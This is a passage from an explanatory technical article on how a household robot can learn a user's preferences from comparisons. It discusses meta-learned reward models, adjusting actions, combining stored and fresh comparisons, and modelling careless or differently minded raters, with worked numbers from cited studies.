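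The robot can avoid this by lowering its confidence in the old weights before each new task. If it lowers its confidence to 90 per cent, about three answers are enough on average. This has little downside when nothing has changed. At 90 per cent confidence, asking about the pair again is worth 0.11 bits, just above the 0.1-bit penalty per question used earlier, so the robot would ask. At 99 per cent, asking would be worth only 0.01 bits, so the robot would not ask.

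A preference outside the feature set is harder to handle. If Ana dislikes the arm passing between her and her screen, no weights on height and time can express that, and more questions about height and time won't help. Her answers will look inconsistent. The robot can detect this by checking its predictions. Suppose its model should predict 85 per cent of her answers but predicts only 18 of 30. A correct model would do that badly less than once in 1,000 times. The robot should then look for a new feature, perhaps by asking her what it missed.

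Current systems don't reliably detect such gaps. Hong and colleagues leave for future work a recogniser that gives no label when a behaviour falls outside its known preferences. Thumm and colleagues report that when a request is unlike the examples in the prompt, the language model tends to make up a preference function instead of leaving it empty. If the robot writes down the rule it has inferred, Ana can at least check it. For example, if it sums up her answers about coffee as "carry everything high", she can correct that before it picks up the eggs.

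## Can a robot learn from many sources first and then from a few answers?

Before Ana answers any questions, her robot could start with a reward model trained on earlier tasks, a policy that already works, or comparisons other people made. Her answers would then only have to correct what the robot gets wrong about her.

### Pretraining a reward model so that it adapts quickly

Hejna and Sadigh (*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, 2022) pretrained a neural reward model on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, then adapted it to new tasks. They reasoned that tasks share parts, so comparisons for opening windows and drawers should also help with opening a door.

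The pretraining uses *meta-learning*, which looks for starting parameters ψ that a few training steps can adapt to a new task:

$$\min_{\psi}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

D_i is the set of comparisons from task i, 𝓛 is the usual preference loss and α is the step size. The expression measures how well the model fits each task after one training step on that task. Ordinary pretraining would minimise the loss before that step. Here the starting model can score a task badly, as long as training on a few comparisons from that task would correct its scores.

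The robot then learns a new task in a loop:

1. The policy acts for 5,000 steps.
2. The user answers 8 to 20 questions. After a random first batch, these are the pairs on which three reward networks disagree most.
3. The reward model goes back to its pretrained parameters and adapts to all the answers so far.
4. Reinforcement learning continues with the new reward.

The reset in the third step matters because pretraining prepared the model for a short adjustment starting from the pretrained parameters. When Hejna and Sadigh started from those parameters but did not reset to them, the robot generally did better than with PEBBLE but worse than with the full method.

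They tested the method on six Meta-World tasks that weren't in the pretraining set, using answers computed by a program instead of given by people, and a twentieth as many as in PEBBLE's largest budgets. The method solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time, and matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers. Halving the number of answers made little difference to the method on three of the tasks.

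Another test is closer to Ben's wish for speed. After pretraining on ten other speeds, a simulated cheetah learned to run at 1.5 metres per second from about 100 answers, while PEBBLE didn't come close with 1,000. This was a fairly easy case because the pretraining speeds included 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second.

### Tests with people and a real arm

One expert user then trained the simulated arm to close a window with 64 answers per policy and a door with 100. The user trained four policies at once, two with each method, so the window needed 256 answers. This took about 45 minutes, including time spent waiting for the robot to learn. Pairs that the networks disagreed about often looked identical to a person, so Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip questions and chose half of the questions at random.

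PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window. Pretraining also made the questions easier to answer, probably because the arm moved towards the object sooner. With pretraining, the user compared a closed window with an open one in one late question. PEBBLE's question at the same stage showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

Pretraining had a drawback on the door-closing task. The arm can close the door by slamming into it, but the pretrained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first. PEBBLE had no such bias and made some progress. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of pretraining constraining the reward model too much. They also expect training from scratch to work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones, though they didn't test this.

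Four people with experience in robot learning also taught a simulated arm to reach a goal, using 48 answers per policy. The pretrained method did better for all four, but performance began to decline when fewer than 75 per cent of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. The researchers chose the goal in these tests, so the results don't show how well the method learns personal taste.

For the tests on a real Franka arm, the policies learned in simulation from computed labels, up to 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The table gives the average distance from the goal on the real arm:

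| Task | Pretrained reward model | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 0.061 m | 0.105 m |
| Reaching, second goal | 0.056 m | 0.129 m |
| Pushing, first goal | 0.188 m | 0.280 m |
| Pushing, second goal | 0.056 m | 0.173 m |

Pretraining reduced the error in every case, but the average error was still above the limit for success on all four goals. Hejna and Sadigh defined success as ending within 0.025 m of the goal for reaching and within 0.05 m for pushing.

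### How many new tasks would justify the pretraining?

The twentyfold saving doesn't count the pretraining labels. Each of the ten Meta-World tasks had 25 variations, such as different object positions, and each variation had 6,000 labelled pairs, which makes 1.5 million labels. If every label costs the same, pretraining pays for itself after

$$N=\frac{\text{pretraining labels}}{\text{labels per task from scratch}-\text{labels per task after pretraining}}$$

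new tasks. Taking 20 times the new budget as the cost of learning from scratch gives:

| New task | Labels after pretraining | Labels from scratch | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close or Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | 395 |
| Door Unlock or Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | 158 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 79 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 32 |
| Average of the six | 817 | 16,333 | 97 |

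If pretraining didn't help on a quarter of new tasks, the average number of tasks needed to break even would rise from 97 to 129. Better methods of learning from scratch raise it further. QPA has since reached 80 per cent success on Door Unlock with 2,000 labels. If that were good enough, pretraining would save only 1,500 labels on such a task and would need 1,000 tasks to break even. The break-even number might fall if the reward model needed less pretraining data, but Hejna and Sadigh varied only the number of labels on the new tasks.

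In their experiments, a script computed the 1.5 million labels from known rewards, so they took no human time. At 5 seconds per label, people would have needed about 2,080 hours. If computed labels are not counted, pretraining saves labelling effort from the first new task. It requires ten earlier tasks with known rewards and, in these experiments, also used scripted policies that could already do them. The researchers suggest that where the rewards are unknown, a company could label behaviour from a task's own policy as better than behaviour from other tasks' policies.

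Neither kind of computed label would show how high people like their cups carried, so the company would have to ask people. If collecting the 20,000 human labels from the earlier example cut the answers needed per user from 100 to 15, pretraining would save labels overall from the 236th user onwards. If good hand-made features had already cut the number to 20, it would take 4,000 users to make up for the 20,000 labels. Pretraining is most useful when the reward model would otherwise need many answers from each user.

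### Fitting a competent policy to one user

Even with a pretrained reward model, the policy still has to learn the task. It is often easier to start with a policy that can already do it. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Rho et al., 2026) reports that, in real cloth folding, tuning pretrained policies on preferences performed better and used samples more efficiently than standard fine-tuning. However, a policy may lose some of its skill while it learns what the user likes.

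Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, leave the original policy unchanged and train a second network to adjust each action before the robot executes it. First, they train a reward model on the user's labels. Then they run the original policy in its environment and sample ten of its possible actions in each state, ordered from most to least likely. The second network adjusts these actions, and the reward model ranks the adjusted versions by the user's preferences.

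Two parts of the loss then pull in different directions. The preference part moves the adjusted version of the policy's favourite action towards the one the user would like best, the second towards the second, and so on. The other part keeps each adjusted action ā near the original a. The formula in the paper simplifies to

$$\max\left(\lVert a-\bar a\rVert^2,\;\epsilon\right)$$

with ε = 1. Changes with a squared size below 1 therefore cost nothing, which gives the network some freedom, while larger ones cost more the larger they get. A further term trains the adjusted actions to predict what happens next, which should make their effects more consistent.

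Wang and colleagues simulated an assistive arm that fed people, gave them drinks and scratched an itch. They defined neutral, cautious and impatient users by different weights on speed, force and spilling, and computed 5,000 labels for each combination of task and user. Averaging their results over the nine combinations gives:

| Method | Task success | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 81% | 13 |
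| Learning from preferences and a simple task reward, without the original policy | 32% | 15 |
| Fine-tuning the original policy on the learned reward | 64% | 44 |
| Adjusting its actions | 76% | 51 |

Adjusting the actions lowered the success rate by about 5 percentage points, compared with 17 for fine-tuning. The preference score is less convincing because it comes from the same learned reward model used to train the adjustments. A network that exploited errors in that model would also score well.

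The user study is a more independent test. Eight participants each gave 200 labels, ten after watching pairs of movements by a real feeding arm and 190 from videos. After further training in simulation was complete, participants tried the original, fine-tuned and adjusted policies three times each, in random order. They rated the adjusted policy significantly higher than both others for satisfaction and for how personal it felt. The fine-tuned policy felt more personal than the original but was no more satisfying. For example, it could slow the arm down for cautious users but might then leave the spoon too far from the mouth.

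At 5 seconds per label, 200 labels take about 17 minutes. The simulated users gave far more than 200 labels, but 200 is still many more than the 15 that can be enough for a small set of hand-made features.

### What stored comparisons add to fresh ones

The company's stored comparisons can also be combined directly with Ana's. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, do this by extending XPO, the optimistic version of DPO. In each round, the user compares two new trajectories. The algorithm adds γ randomly chosen stored pairs to all the fresh ones so far, then updates the policy with the DPO loss and the optimism term. With γ = 0, it is the same as XPO. After T fresh labels, and leaving out minor factors, the shortfall is at most about

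$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\gamma/T)\,S}{T}}$$

where S measures how much the robot still has to explore. Stored data makes S smaller, but a large γ makes the factor 1 + γ/T larger. Bose and colleagues explain that too much weight on the stored data can hold back exploration.

When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, methods that use only stored or only fresh data provably need a number of labels proportional to d² in the worst case. The hybrid method needs fresh labels in proportion to d × d_h, where d_h is the number of directions in feature space that the stored comparisons cover poorly. With eight features and two poorly covered directions, d × d_h is 16, while d² is 64. The stored comparisons can help even if they include no good behaviour.

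Bose and colleagues conclude that the hybrid method is provably better than either method alone, but their proof guarantees this only when the stored data covers nearly all of a very large number of directions. Of the three bounds, only the hybrid method's contains the exponential factor. Even if the reward range is only one point, this factor multiplies the number of labels by about 55, which far outweighs the fourfold reduction in the example.

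The experiment used a synthetic problem with 500 possible responses and 100 features, and the hybrid method started with 500 stored comparisons. It had a smaller shortfall than methods that used only stored or only fresh comparisons, even with the same total number of labels. But the stored and fresh labels came from the same reward, as if Ana had given them all.

Stored data is also useful in different ways before and after the robot has finished learning. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) proves, for reinforcement learning in general, that the final policy benefits when the stored data covers the best behaviour. Losses during learning can also fall when the data covers only poor behaviour, presumably because the robot doesn't have to try it again. Over N₁ fresh attempts, the total loss scales roughly as

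$$\frac{N_1}{\sqrt{N_0/C+N_1}}$$

where N₀ is the number of stored attempts and C describes how poorly they cover the relevant behaviour. With C = 10, a thousand stored attempts count as much as 100 fresh ones and cut the total loss over the next 100 by 29 per cent. With C = 100, they cut it by only 5 per cent.

A robot can also learn from demonstrations before it learns from a user's answers. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that losses during online preference learning approach zero as the number of expert demonstrations grows. The demonstrations only help Ana if the expert shares her taste.

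### When other people's labels help or mislead

Other people's labels may be less useful than Ana's because those people were careless or because they wanted something else. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, describe the two problems separately:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[R_{\vartheta}(A)-R_{\vartheta}(B)]\big),\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal{N}(\theta,\,1/\lambda^2)$$

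Here β measures how carefully the rater answers (it isn't the KL weight from DPO). The rater's own set of weights is ϑ, the user's is θ, and λ is larger when ϑ and θ are likely to be close.

Labels from careless raters still help, but the robot needs more of them. A rater with β = 0.5 chooses the better of two paths 62 per cent of the time when their scores differ by one point, compared with 73 per cent for a rater with β = 1. When the two paths score about the same, the robot needs about four times as many labels at β = 0.5 to learn a weight equally precisely. The company can collect these extra labels, and the mistakes average out as long as the robot doesn't treat them as careful answers.

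Collecting more labels doesn't correct a difference in taste. Suppose a huge dataset establishes that the raters value 10 cm of height at 2 points, while Ana values it at 3. With λ = 1, the robot expects her to differ from them by about 1 point, and roughly four of her answers move its estimate halfway to her true weight. With λ = 10, it expects a difference of only 0.1 points, and getting halfway takes about 400 answers. (Both numbers assume nearly even choices between paths that differ by 10 cm.)

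Hybrid preference optimisation has no such setting, because it assumes that all the labels follow one reward. Suppose the company's raters share Ben's taste and choose the higher, slower path 12 per cent of the time. If the robot mixes 500 of their answers with 15 of Ana's, the higher path is chosen in 14 per cent of the comparisons. With 15 answers from the raters and 15 from Ana, the figure is 43 per cent. The robot would still take the lower path more often, although Ana prefers the higher one.

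Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm, warmPref-PS, turns the stored comparisons into a probability distribution over the user's weights. It then uses *posterior sampling*, in which the robot draws one plausible set of weights, acts as if they were correct and updates the distribution from the result. Ana would score each delivery instead of comparing two. In a synthetic problem with ten options, five stored comparisons from a mediocre rater cut the total loss by 25 to 50 per cent.

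The method also did better than its competitors when the researchers gave it the wrong β or λ. However, the true λ in the wrong-λ test was 1,000, so the rater and the user wanted practically the same thing. The result is therefore little evidence that the method would work if the company's raters all prefer low, fast deliveries and the user doesn't.

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons in both phases and doesn't assume the robot knows how its actions change the world. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts from the stored data. In each round, it draws two plausible combinations of reward and environment, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and gets a preference between the two trajectories. PSPL is judged only by its final policy, so it can use the learning phase purely for exploration.

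Their bound on the final shortfall falls with more stored labels and better raters. Here γ stands for the proof's upper limit on the rater's error rate. With 100 stored labels, the bound falls by 79 per cent when γ = 0.5, but by only about 10 per cent when γ = 0.8. In the proof, an answer is an error if it contradicts the rater's own scores. Ben therefore makes no errors when he consistently chooses low paths, so the bound is little help in judging raters with different tastes. In two simple simulated control problems, PSPL did better when the stored labels came from raters whose weights were closer to the true ones, when there were more labels, and when the raters were more careful.

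The robot could also rely on the same raters more for some features than for others. Nearly everyone wants the coffee to stay in the cup, so a large λ is reasonable for spilling, while height and speed need a smaller one. If the company records who gave each label, it can estimate λ from how much people's weights vary. For example, a standard deviation of 1 point for height gives λ = 1. Without those records, λ is hard to estimate because differences in taste look much like careless answers.
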